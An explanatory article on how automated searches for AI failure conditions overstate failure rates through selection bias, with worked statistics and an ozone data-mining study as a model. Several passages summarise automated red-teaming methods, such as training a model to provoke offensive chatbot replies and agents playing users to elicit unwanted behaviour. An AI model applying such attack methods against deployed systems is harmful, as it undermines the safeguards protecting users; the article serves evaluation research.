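# Selection bias in automated searches for the conditions under which AI systems fail, and which overfitting checks from extreme-event data mining apply

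## What does an automated search for failure conditions report?

An automated search for failure conditions takes an AI system's results on many kinds of input and lists the kinds on which the system fails most often. Developers run such searches because an acceptable average can hide poor performance on some kinds of input. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse, was 0.35 over some 30,000 people but 0.56 over the roughly 400 who held doctorates.

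An automated search may examine hundreds or thousands of groups before ranking one first, and a group can rank first partly by luck. If its failure rate is then calculated from the same results, that luck inflates the rate. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases where the measurements that help to choose a pattern also describe how strong it is. The rarer the failures, the more a few unlucky cases affect the rate. Researchers who mined weather data in 2016 for the causes of extreme ozone faced a similar problem, and AI auditors might borrow some of their checks.

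### Terms

Take an invented example: an assistant that answers questions about medicine leaflets.

A *condition* is a stated property of inputs, such as "the leaflet has two or more tables". Machine-learning researchers call the cases that meet a condition a *slice*. A slice's *failure rate* is its number of failures divided by its number of cases, so 3 failures in 60 questions is a failure rate of 5%.

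An *extreme failure* is an output past a severity line set in advance. If the assistant misspells a drug's name, that is an ordinary error. The company might set its line at a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten or more. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's evaluation tool of the same name, which uses such a line. A model scores each test conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly an unwanted behaviour appears, and the headline figure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. A line at 8 would give lower rates for the same conversations, so the line must be set before anyone sees the scores.

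The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For the leaflets, a short rule that compares the dose in the answer with the dose in the leaflet might be enough. Vaguer failures need a person or a model, whose mistakes then affect the measured failure rate. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the hand scores and agreed with them most consistently at the two ends of the scale.

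*Search data* are the cases and outcomes used to choose which conditions to report, such as 4,000 leaflet questions with the assistant's answers. *Fresh data* are cases not used to propose, choose or tune a condition, such as 1,000 further questions that the company set aside before the search began. They stop being fresh as soon as someone uses their results to revise a condition, for example by changing "two or more tables" to "three or more".

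Slice searches normally run on cases outside the model's training data, because a model makes few mistakes on the data it was trained on, and those few reveal little. Papers often call these cases "held-out data", which causes confusion because they are held out only from training. The search has used every one of them, so they count as search data when checking a condition.

### Three kinds of search

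**Slice search** groups an AI system's results on a fixed set of labelled cases in different ways, without running the system on new inputs. Slice Finder, built by Chung and colleagues, defines a slice by a list of feature values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It compares the average loss inside the slice with the average loss over all remaining cases, and keeps the slice if the difference is statistically significant and large relative to the spread of the losses. It starts with single features and adds one more at a time, but does not subdivide slices it has already marked as problems. The possible conditions are therefore fixed once somebody has chosen the features and divided the numerical ones into ranges, but the results influence which of those conditions the program tests.

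Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, wanted a guarantee that the search finds the true top of the list. Their program covers all combinations of features above a minimum size, skipping only those that provably cannot score high enough, and ranks them by

score = α(s/e − 1) − (1 − α)(n/m − 1)

where s is the average error in the slice, e the average error overall, n the number of cases, m the number in the slice, and α a weight that the user sets. A high error rate raises the score and a small slice lowers it. Suppose a model fails on 5% of 10,000 cases and α is 0.95. A slice of 400 cases with a 20% failure rate scores 1.65. A slice of 100 cases with a 40% failure rate scores 1.70 and comes out ahead, but one failure fewer among those 100 cases would reverse the order.

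The two teams disagree about how serious the risk of false discoveries is. Chung and colleagues warn that small slices are noisy and that simply searching for the worst one will turn up false discoveries, so they correct for the number of slices tested. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because they set a minimum slice size (by default 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger) and have a person inspect the results. These safeguards seem too weak for extreme failures. Thirty-two cases may be enough to notice that a model fails half the time, but if the true failure rate is 1 in 100, most slices of that size will contain no failures, and a slice with one failure will show a rate of about 3%.

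Photographs and free text have no ready-made feature columns, so *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turns each input into a list of numbers in a space shared with written text. It then clusters the inputs using those numbers, the model's predictions and the correct labels, and looks for a phrase that lies close to each cluster. The candidates depend on the errors, so nobody could have listed them beforehand. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lets an optimiser pick the cases that have the highest loss while lying close to one another, up to a set share of the data. This search is even less restricted, because almost any subset of the cases is a candidate, and a person has to work out afterwards what the chosen cases have in common.

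**Red teaming** means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In the automated version, a language model writes the prompts, so the search varies the wording of the input and scores a judge's verdict on the reply. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write half a million opening questions for a chatbot. A classifier for offensive text flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%. At that stage, the replies had not influenced the questions. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with a reward for drawing offensive replies, and the flagged share rose above 40%. By then, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well.

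*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grows its list of questions from the start of the search, arranging them in a tree. For each question, the program counts the follow-up questions that came from it and how many of those the target model got wrong. It tends to branch from questions with a high ratio of failures to follow-ups, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Some follow-ups move to a new topic, and others change a name or a detail in the old question. Only at the end does the program cluster the failures and have a language model describe each cluster, so it defines the conditions after finding the failures that support them.

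**Scenario search** runs the AI system in a simulated world. For driving software, engineers can vary how fast a pedestrian steps out, how wet the road is and how far away the car is. The score is often a continuous quantity, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, so near misses are informative too. The engineers can run a fixed grid of scenes, or they can let an optimiser add scenes one at a time, placing each near the last close call.

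For chat assistants, another language model can replace the simulator. In Bloom, a model writes a batch of scenarios before the target assistant has answered anything. An agent then plays the user and any software tools, adapting to what the target does, until the unwanted behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. Anthropic's companion tool Petri adapts more freely and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach.

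An auditor with a fixed list of candidates can count them and work out how many would look bad by chance, but a growing list has no such count to start from.

### Four claims in one line of a report

Suppose the search on the leaflet assistant produces this line:

> Tenfold dose errors appeared in 9 of 60 answers (15%) for leaflets with two or more tables, compared with 40 of 3,940 (1%) for all other leaflets. This was the worst of 300 conditions.

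A reader could take four different claims from it:

1. *Existence*: the assistant sometimes gets a dose wrong by a factor of ten.
2. *Rate*: it does so on 15% of questions about leaflets with two or more tables.
3. *Comparison*: it does worse on these leaflets than on the others.
4. *Explanation*: the tables are the reason.

One verified failure is enough to show that a failure exists. If someone checks one of the nine answers against the leaflet and finds the wrong dose, that answer is wrong whether the search tried 300 conditions or three million.

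It matters whether a reported failure has been verified. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, examined 630 records of attacks on AI agents and found a gap of 73 to 100 percentage points between the success rate assigned by a model judge and the rate at which the attacks actually executed, so a judge's verdict alone cannot establish that even one attack worked. Perez and colleagues advise using a classifier with many false alarms only to nominate candidates, which people or other classifiers then confirm. Huang and colleagues restrict their search to questions with a checkable answer.

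The value of an existence claim depends on the failure. In ordinary software, one failed test reliably indicates a fault. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), which groups a coding agent's tests into slices, argues that this does not hold for systems built on language models, because outputs vary and a new version can be better overall but still miss cases that the old one got right. One failed coding task therefore reveals little about the system, but a company might well withdraw the assistant because of a single tenfold overdose.

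A claim about a failure rate needs many cases, a sampling method that can be stated, and a judge whose error rate is small compared with the failure rate. Even without a search, 9 failures in 60 cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 26%. Searching adds the winner's curse, in which the best-scoring of several noisy candidates tends to score above its true value. A rate also depends on how the inputs were produced. The chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested gave offensive replies to 3.7% of one set of questions and to over 40% of another. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the model that plays the user could shift Bloom's results substantially, and they ask that Bloom figures be cited only with their settings. Of their two tools, they intend Petri for finding examples of a behaviour and Bloom for measuring how often it occurs.

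People can also misdescribe where a model fails when they work from the cases a search picked. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 15 computer science students looked at groups of photographs and wrote down where they thought an image model was failing. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 70 (51%) named a group on which the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower. Descriptions of groups found by the search tool Domino were right most often, at 73%, compared with 35% for photographs picked at random from the model's errors. Whether a description was right was not significantly related to how many photographs in the group fitted it. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools select the failures within a category and leave out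 the successes. The description "fails on stop signs in snow" could then fit every picture in a group even if the model does not generally fail on stop signs in snow.

A comparison needs failure rates for cases that meet the condition and cases that don't, with both sets gathered in the same way and scored by the same judge. Repantis and colleagues ran a controlled test in which a model had to find codes in linked tables. It failed on 65% of the questions that took a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the rest, a difference of 57.5 percentage points. The leaflet line is a stronger claim than a comparison, because "worst of 300" ranks this condition as worse than every other candidate, including any whose true failure rate is almost the same. To support that ranking, the auditor has to account for all 300 candidates, and 60 cases are unlikely to be enough to determine the order of the worst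 few.

None of this would show that the tables cause the errors, because leaflets with several tables are probably also longer and may cover more drugs. The direct test is to rewrite the same leaflets with the tables as sentences, ask the same questions and see whether the errors go away. In the lookup experiment, one condition that passed the checks of Repantis and colleagues was a long chain combined with flattened table formatting, which had a failure rate of 57.5% against 29.2% elsewhere. The published rates imply that long-chain questions without the flattening failed 72.5% of the time, so among long-chain questions the flattened tables went with fewer errors. A reader who saw only the first comparison could wrongly blame the formatting. Repantis and colleagues treat five of their six confirmed conditions as signs of one common pattern, and they state that passing their checks does not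 establish a cause.

In some models, researchers can test the cause of an error directly. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses image models that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the diagnosis from those predictions. Researchers can overwrite one concept and see how much the diagnosis changes, which is much better evidence about the source of an error than a label shared by the failed cases. General-purpose language models don't have a layer of readable concepts, so auditors have to change the input instead.

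Every figure in the leaflet line comes from the same 4,000 questions that the search used to rank tables first. Which of the four claims still hold when the same data is used both to choose the condition and to measure it?

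## Why does the worst condition found look worse than it is, and by how much?

Only the existence claim is safe when a search uses the same data to select a condition and measure it. The other three claims depend on the 15% figure, and the search ranked this condition first because that figure was high.

### Noise and a choice

A condition's true failure rate is the rate an auditor would find with an unlimited supply of inputs that meet it. With a limited supply, the auditor sees

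observed rate = true rate + noise

The noise in an observed failure rate comes from which inputs were sampled and, if the system's answers to the same input vary, from which answers it gave. For a condition chosen in advance, this noise averages zero over repeated samples, so the observed rate is an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

Noise averages zero across all the conditions, but it averages above zero for the condition ranked first. A condition can rank first because its true rate is high, because its sample was unlucky, or both, so the top condition has usually had more bad luck than a typical one. Arbuzov (2026) shows in *Decision System Engineering* that if the conditions all have the same true rate, the one with the highest score is always the one with the largest upward error. The overestimate is called the "winner's curse", after auctions for things like oil leases, where the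 highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value.

### Two hundred identical conditions

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of failing on any input. A search tests 200 conditions with 50 inputs each, and no input belongs to more than one condition. No condition is worse than any other, so an ideal report would name none.

Each condition produces one failure on average. The chance that a given condition produces four or more is only 1.8%, but with 200 conditions, at least one does in 97% of searches. The worst condition has 4.55 failures on average, so its measured failure rate is about 9%, although its true rate is 2%. In one search out of eleven, the worst condition has six or more failures, which gives a measured rate of 12% or higher.

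The same calculation for a common failure and for a very rare one gives:

| True failure rate | Failures expected in 50 inputs | Average failures in the worst of 200 conditions | Reported rate | Reported rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 29.6 | 59% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 4.55 | 9.1% | 4.6 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.3% | 16 |

The common failure has the largest overstatement in percentage points, at 19, but the smallest relative to its true rate. The noise in an observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n the number of inputs. As p falls, the noise shrinks more slowly than p does, so it makes up a larger share of the observed rate. The relative error depends mostly on np, the expected number of failures. To measure the 2% failure with the same relative precision as the 40% failure, the auditor would need about 1,600 inputs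 per condition instead of 50.

Adding conditions raises the worst observed rate less than one might expect. That rate would average 5.4% with 10 conditions instead of 200, and 11.5% with 2,000. Adding inputs to each condition has a larger effect. With 500 inputs per condition, the worst observed rate across 200 conditions would fall to just under 4%.

An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal the problem. The exact 95% interval for 4 failures in 50 inputs runs from 2.2% to 19.2%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. The worst condition has at least four failures in 97% of searches, so its interval misses the true rate 97% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The interval is correct for a condition chosen before testing, but the search chose this one afterward because it had the most failures.

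Chance variation also inflates summaries of how much the conditions differ, even when the auditor doesn't pick out a single worst one. In the 2% example, the observed rates run from 0% to about 9% although the true rates are identical, so any such summary will show differences. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) demonstrates this for common measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups of people. The measures come out too high on average, especially when some groups are small, and intervals made by resampling the same data often miss the true disparity. Dropping the small groups reduces the error but leaves the people in them out of the analysis.

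Small conditions also tend to fill both ends of the ranking. If half of the 200 conditions had 500 inputs and half had 50, the worst condition would almost always be one of the small ones. The apparently safest would also be small, because about 36 of the 100 small conditions would show no failures. Arbuzov lists this among the known effects of ranking noisy scores. If tiny conditions dominate the top of the list, an auditor should suspect noise before suspecting that the system has many narrow weaknesses.

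The leaflet result is too large to be explained by this kind of luck alone. If all 300 conditions had the overall failure rate of 1.2% and 60 cases each, the worst would show about 4 failures on average, and a count of 9 would turn up in fewer than 1 search in 10,000. So the assistant probably does get more doses wrong when a leaflet has several tables, provided the 300 conditions were fixed before anyone saw the results. The true failure rate for those leaflets is still likely to be lower than 15%.

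### A formula for the overstatement

When the true rates differ, part of the worst condition's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of it is not. They study language-model systems that propose several changes to themselves, score each change on a small set of tasks and keep the best. Applied to failure conditions, their result is

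expected overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

The symbols mean the following:

- σ is the standard deviation of the observed rates across the conditions. It combines the spread of the true rates, s, with the noise in each observed rate, e, so that σ² = s² + e².
- h² is s²/σ², the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between conditions. It is 0 if the conditions differ only by luck and close to 1 if luck plays almost no part.
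- κ is the largest value one should expect among K independent draws from a standard bell curve, where K is the number of conditions. It is 0 for one condition, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 2.75 for 200.

On average, the worst condition's observed rate lies σκ above the mean of all conditions. A share h² of that gap is real, and the remaining 1 − h² is noise. Animal breeders have long used the same reasoning to predict how much of selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

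Substituting the definitions into the formula gives an overstatement of κe²/√(s² + e²). This is zero if the auditor tested only one condition, because κ is then 0. It is negligible if each condition has so many inputs that e is tiny, or if the true rates differ by far more than the noise. Otherwise, it can be substantial even when the worst condition is a real problem. For example, if there are 200 conditions with 50 inputs each, the average failure rate is 40%, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the worst condition will show a rate of roughly 73%, of which about 11 points are noise. That condition really is much worse than average, but its failure rate on new inputs will be nearer 62%.

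The formula assumes that both the noise and the true failure rates follow a bell curve. When every condition has a true rate of 40%, it predicts a highest observed rate of 59%, matching the exact calculation. When every true rate is 2%, it predicts 7.4%, but the exact answer is 9.1%. A condition expected to produce one failure can produce five or six but never fewer than zero, so the noise has a long tail on the high side, where the search picks. For extreme failures, the formula is therefore better read as giving the minimum inflation than as giving the exact amount to subtract.

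### Overlapping conditions and adaptive searches

Unlike the 200 conditions in the example, real conditions have inputs in common, since many leaflets with two or more tables will also be longer than five pages. If two conditions of equal size share half their cases, their noise has a correlation of about 0.5, so the second condition adds less than a full extra chance of a bad result by luck.

One can express this as an effective number of candidates. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as K² divided by the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of candidates, counting each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. The result is K if the candidates are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the automated searches for trading strategies in *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), about 100 trials were equivalent to 6 to 8 independent ones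 by one measure and 10 to 32 by another.

Putting this effective number straight into the formula for the overstatement, however, can make the estimated bias much too small. For 200 candidates that all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the effective number is about 4, for which κ is 1.03. But the largest of 200 such scores lies on average 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, as it would for 24 independent candidates, so using 4 would cut the estimated bias almost in half. An auditor who simply counts every condition will overstate the role of luck, but that is the safer error when the report is about to name one condition as the cause of failures.

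Similarity between candidate models has probably made reusing test sets less harmful in machine learning. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for almost a decade. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. A calculation that accounts for this similarity allows a test set to evaluate about four times as many models, at the same accuracy, as a standard calculation does.

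The largest error can grow faster when a search adapts to its results. If a search fixes its k candidates in advance and scores them all on the same n cases, the largest error grows in proportion to √((log k)/n). Mania and colleagues contrast this with a search that uses earlier scores to build later candidates, where the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). With 200 candidates, √(k/n) is about six times √((log k)/n).

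An adaptive search is much more exposed to selection bias for two reasons. First, each result affects which condition it tests next, so it could have tested many conditions that it didn't. A count of failures in 50 cases can take 51 values, so a search that uses each count to pick the next condition could have arrived at any of 51⁴, or 6.8 million, candidates by the fifth round. Second, it can accumulate noise. For example, it might try 200 meaningless features, note which ones happened to go with slightly more failures, and then propose the condition "has many of these features". That condition combines the small chance excess of failures from each of those features, although it appears in the log as a single candidate.

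These are worst cases, and overfitting can be less severe in practice. A team that included Benjamin Recht, one of Mania's co-authors, built new test data for ImageNet and found little or no overfitting from years of adaptive reuse. This is only mildly reassuring for failure searches, because those models were scored on 50,000 images and got about a quarter of them wrong, while a search for extreme failures may rank conditions by three or four events. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that analysts can easily overfit even a held-out set by repeatedly consulting it and adapting to the answers.

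### Boundaries drawn around the failures

So far, each condition has included every case that met its description, successes as well as failures. Some tools can instead pick individual cases, which creates a bias that does not depend on noise.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of "zebras with people". A tool built to find groups with many errors might return only the 10% that the classifier got wrong. A person sees zebras and people in every returned photograph and labels the group "zebras with people". The classifier's accuracy on this group is 0%, and the person mistakes this for its accuracy on all photographs of zebras with people.

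The numbers in that report would be correct for the photographs the tool returned, but not for the description attached to them, which also fits nine times as many photographs that the classifier got right. More data would not help. The tool could return 100 errors from 1,000 photographs of zebras and people, or 10,000 errors from 100,000, and the apparent accuracy would be 0% both times. The winner's curse, by contrast, shrinks as the number of photographs in each condition grows.

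The more freely a search can draw its boundaries, the more exposed it is to selection bias. A slice search over fixed features that selects leaflets with two or more tables has to count all of them, including those the assistant handled well. The optimiser of Yu and colleagues can leave out such successes because it may pick almost any set of neighbouring cases with high losses. Searches that choose numerical cut-offs lie in between. Suppose that 60 leaflets have more than 1,000 words and the assistant fails on 6 of them, or 10%. If it succeeds on the 20 shortest, the search can exclude them all by raising the cut-off, without removing any success individually. The failure rate then rises to 6 in 40, or 15%.

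A high error rate inside a returned group is therefore weak evidence that its cases have anything in common. Plumb and colleagues point out that a random handful of misclassified images would also have a high error rate. *GH-ESD* (2025), a tool for finding the weaknesses of vision models, applies a stricter criterion by requiring errors to become more likely the more strongly a case fits the group's description. For example, if people in the picture confuse the classifier, it should misclassify a zebra in a crowd more often than a zebra with one distant tourist. This criterion at least takes into account cases that fit the description but did not fail.

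### How large the overstatement was in experiments

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in a search for better task instructions. A language model started with a one-sentence instruction. In each of 20 rounds, it saw the current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program scored these on the same selection set every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items not used for selection.

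The main study, whose hypotheses were written down before the first run, used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages by intent, and solving school mathematics problems. The table shows the final score on the selection set minus the accuracy on the held-out items, in percentage points, averaged over eight runs.

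| Model and task | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, question types | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, bank messages | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four rows and just missed significance for the bank messages. The bank messages also give the clearest example of a higher score without better performance. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the held-out items fell by 0.6.

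The formula's predictions were fairly accurate. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items and compared each winner's measured lead over its rivals with its real lead. With 16 selection items, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the model and task. The formula's prediction of this share was off by 6 percentage points on average. In the main study, a version of the statistical model that accounts for the rule "keep only if better" predicted that, with 16 items, the changes accepted in the first round would look 9.0 points better than they were. The actual difference was 9.1 points. These figures are averages, and individual tasks differed from the prediction by up to 6 points.

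The formula stops applying after the first round because the search has already used the selection set. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was 7.6 points too high during the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in the second half of the run. But changes that replaced an already selected instruction looked only 5.2 points better than they were, on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for a fresh selection set. This may be because an instruction selected by luck has an inflated score that its successors must beat. The same effect may slow the growth of the overestimate in a failure search that keeps refining its worst condition, since each refinement has to beat a failure rate that is already too high.

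Two widely available tools for improving prompts also overstated their gains. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an instruction based on its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a set of instructions at the start and searches among them. With 16 validation items and a budget of 2,250 scored examples, GEPA's improvement on question types was 45.0 points by its own scores but 18.5 on held-out items. On bank messages, the improvement was 22.5 points by its own scores and 3.7 on held-out items. MIPROv2 overstated its gains by 5.5 points on question types and 6.6 on bank messages, where it returned instructions slightly worse than the one it started from.

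With 256 validation items, the overstatement was below 4 points for both tools. For GEPA, the larger validation set was only part of the reason. GEPA also had fewer candidates to choose from, because scoring each one used more of the budget. It had collected 9 when the budget ran out, compared with 91 in the runs with 16 items. None of this contradicts GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

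Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, say the confusion behind such scores is between which candidate looked best on the sample and how well the search's choice would do on new data if one ran the whole search again. A winning score shows only the first. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, estimating the second could change the verdict on whether a tuned system was better than the untuned one.

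### From successes to failures

These experiments all selected the highest accuracy, whereas a search for failures selects the lowest. The derivation is the same with the sign reversed, and the bias should be about the same size for failure rates in the middle of the scale.

The symmetry breaks down near the ends of the scale. In the earlier example of 200 conditions with a true failure rate of 2%, a search for the *best* condition would find one with no failures and report an accuracy of 100%, which is 2 points too high, the largest overestimate possible. The search for the worst condition is off by 7 points, because an unlucky condition can have five or six failures. For rare failures, results from prompt optimisation are therefore likely to understate the selection bias in a search for the worst condition.

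Hu and Tang did not test that case, and their setting differs from a failure audit in other ways. They scored rewrites of one instruction, four at a time, on the same items, whereas an audit may compare hundreds of conditions that each cover different cases. They checked answers against a known solution, so the results contained no errors from a judge. They also did not examine coding tasks or AI agents. Subtracting their 13 to 20 points from the figures in a failure report would therefore be wrong. Direct measurements on failure patterns are scarce, but in one audit by Repantis and colleagues, a difference in error rates shrank from 0.36 to 0.05 on held-out cases.

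### Errors that new data do not remove

The noise in the derivation came from sampling, so it would change with a new sample. Some measurement errors persist across samples. If a model judge wrongly flags polite refusals in Spanish as harmful, a search will identify "prompts in Spanish" as a failure condition, and the same judge will repeat the error on fresh prompts.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how badly this can go when a statistical model stands in for real outcomes. They study the common procedure of fitting a model to past data, using it to find the best decisions, and using a model again to estimate how good those decisions are. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong in regions where it has seen few examples. An optimiser then tends to select decisions from the regions where the model's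 errors make them look better than they are. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome rises steadily across nearly the whole range of possible decisions, then drops to zero at the very end. A straight line fits almost all of the data well, but it predicts the best outcome at that end.

Splitting the data does not solve this, because a second model fitted to separate data will produce nearly the same line as the first. Bastani and colleagues simulated an agency settling refugees, with 33,000 past cases and 43 locations. In the simulation, no assignment could raise employment, but the standard method still gave an estimated gain of around 60%, in the same range as published estimates for real programmes. A method that used only the outcomes of refugees who had gone to the recommended place was right on average, but it had so few matching cases that its estimates were very unstable.

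Their study concerns decisions, so applying it to failure searches is an inference. The finding should not apply to a slice search that compares real answers with known solutions. It matters where a learned model supplies the score, as when an optimiser looks for dangerous driving scenes with a fast approximation of the simulator, or when red teaming uses a model as judge. These searches deliberately target unusual inputs, where such a model has the least training data.

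Adding more judges of the same kind is a poor defence. In Arbuzov's model, averaging removes the errors that judges make independently and leaves the ones they share. Language models trained on much the same data might have biases with a correlation of 0.9, in which case a panel of twelve would reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. The panel's scores would still become steadier, so a repeated measurement would look more convincing without being more accurate.

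## How did a study of extreme ozone guard its search against overfitting?

Ozone near the ground forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapours, and it harms people's lungs. Hot, sunny days with little wind are known to bring high ozone, but scientists know less about what separates an extreme day from one that is merely high. In Atlanta, the days with the most ozone were hot but not the hottest. Russell, Cooley and colleagues (2016), in *Data Mining to Investigate the Meteorological Drivers for Extreme Ground Level Ozone Events*, searched weather records for the conditions that set extreme days apart. They wanted leads for atmospheric chemists, whose models tend to predict the most extreme episodes poorly.

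The data covered 4,037 days in Atlanta and 4,055 in Charlotte, North Carolina, all between April and October from 1992 to 2010. For each day, the team took the highest eight-hour average of ozone and the weather in a grid cell about 30 kilometres wide. They started with 18 weather variables and added transformed versions, versions at other spatial scales, and interactions, which are products of two variables that let the effect of one depend on the level of the other.

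An auditor looking for the conditions under which an AI system fails has much the same problem. The bad outcome is rare, and there are too many possible descriptions to test every combination. Either search can overfit, which means picking up chance patterns that would not recur in new data.

A slice search is usually used to find how often a system fails under a given condition. Russell and colleagues contrast that kind of question with their own: "What conditions are most strongly associated with the extreme observations?" Under their measure, a weather pattern that accounts for only a few of the extreme days scores badly, even if ozone is extreme every time the pattern occurs.

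### Measuring whether weather and ozone are extreme together

The method combines the chosen variables into a single weather index:

index = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ

Each X is a weather variable converted to a bell-curve scale, and each β is a weight that an optimiser sets. The method then puts the index and the ozone level on a common scale that stretches out the extremes. On this scale, a level that 1 day in 20 exceeds becomes about 20, and a level that 1 day in 100 exceeds becomes about 100.

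If Z₁ is the index on this scale and Z₂ is the ozone level, each day gets the value

|Z₁ − Z₂| / (Z₁ + Z₂)

The measure γ (gamma) is the average of this value over the days on which Z₁ + Z₂ is very large. If ozone reaches a 1-in-100 level, Z₂ is 100. The value is 0 if the weather index is equally extreme that day, and 75/125, or 0.6, if the index is only at a 1-in-25 level. If the index is at a level that two days in five exceed, Z₁ is about 2 and the value is 0.96. γ ranges from 0, when the index and ozone always reach the same extremes together, to 1, when their extremes do not coincide. Statisticians call the tendency of extremes to coincide tail dependence. For temperature alone in Atlanta, γ was about 0.72, which is fairly weak dependence.

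A simpler measure would be the share of days with the index above some high threshold on which ozone is above it too. An AI system's failure rate under a condition is also based on a count. Russell and colleagues could not give such a measure to an optimiser, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which direction is better. Two indexes that each match 60 extreme days out of 200 get the same score, even if one misses the remaining 140 narrowly and the other misses them by a wide margin. γ differs between the two because it depends on the distances.

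The usual cut-off in the statistics of extremes causes a similar difficulty. It counts every day above a threshold fully and ignores every day below it. But the weights affect Z₁, so days move back and forth across the line as the optimiser adjusts them, and the score jumps each time. The team replaced the line with a gradual one, in which each day counts with the weight

Φ((Z₁ + Z₂ − r₀)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, r₀ is the threshold, and σ sets how gradual the rise is. In their simulation, r₀ was 40, a level that 5% of cases exceeded, and σ was 1.25. A case with a sum of 37.5 then has a weight of 0.02, one at 40 a weight of 0.5, and one at 42.5 a weight of 0.98. Russell's dissertation, *Understanding extreme behavior by optimizing tail dependence*, also proves that estimates made with a smooth threshold converge on the true value as the data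 grow.

With the threshold at the top 5%, only about 200 of Atlanta's 4,037 days have much influence on γ. They include days when only ozone or only the weather index was extreme, and both kinds make the score worse.

### Choosing among sets of variables

Adding a variable cannot make the best possible fit worse, because the optimiser can set the new weight to zero. Choosing variables by the fitted γ therefore favours longer lists, even when the added variables are irrelevant.

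To counter this, Russell and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They randomly divided the days into ten equal parts, called folds, chose the weights on nine of them, and calculated γ on the tenth with those weights fixed. They repeated this until each fold had been left out once, then averaged the ten results. An irrelevant variable that improves the fit to nine folds by chance should not help on the tenth. In Atlanta, each held-out fold contained only about 20 extreme days, so the individual results must have been noisy.

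The cross-validated γ then guided the choice of variables. The program represented each set of variables as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each variable included. It searched the strings by simulated annealing, a method that starts from one candidate and repeatedly tries a changed version. A better version always replaces the current one, while a worse version replaces it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is how much worse its score is and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For example, the program accepts a change that worsens the score by 0.01 37% of the time at a temperature of 0.01, but less than 1% of the time at 0.002. Accepting some worse sets early on helps the search move away from a set that is better only than similar sets.

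People normally use simulated annealing to find the single best candidate, but this team wanted several good ones to compare. They did not believe the true relationship was among their candidates, and they thought more than one combination of weather could probably produce extreme ozone.

### A simulation with known causes

To see whether the method could find real causes, Russell and colleagues wrote some themselves. They generated 5,000 independent cases with five variables. The first four followed correlated bell curves, and the fifth was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The response was

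Y = −0.3X₁ + X₂ − 0.75X₄ − X₂² + 6Φ[(X₁ − q)/0.35]X₅ + ε

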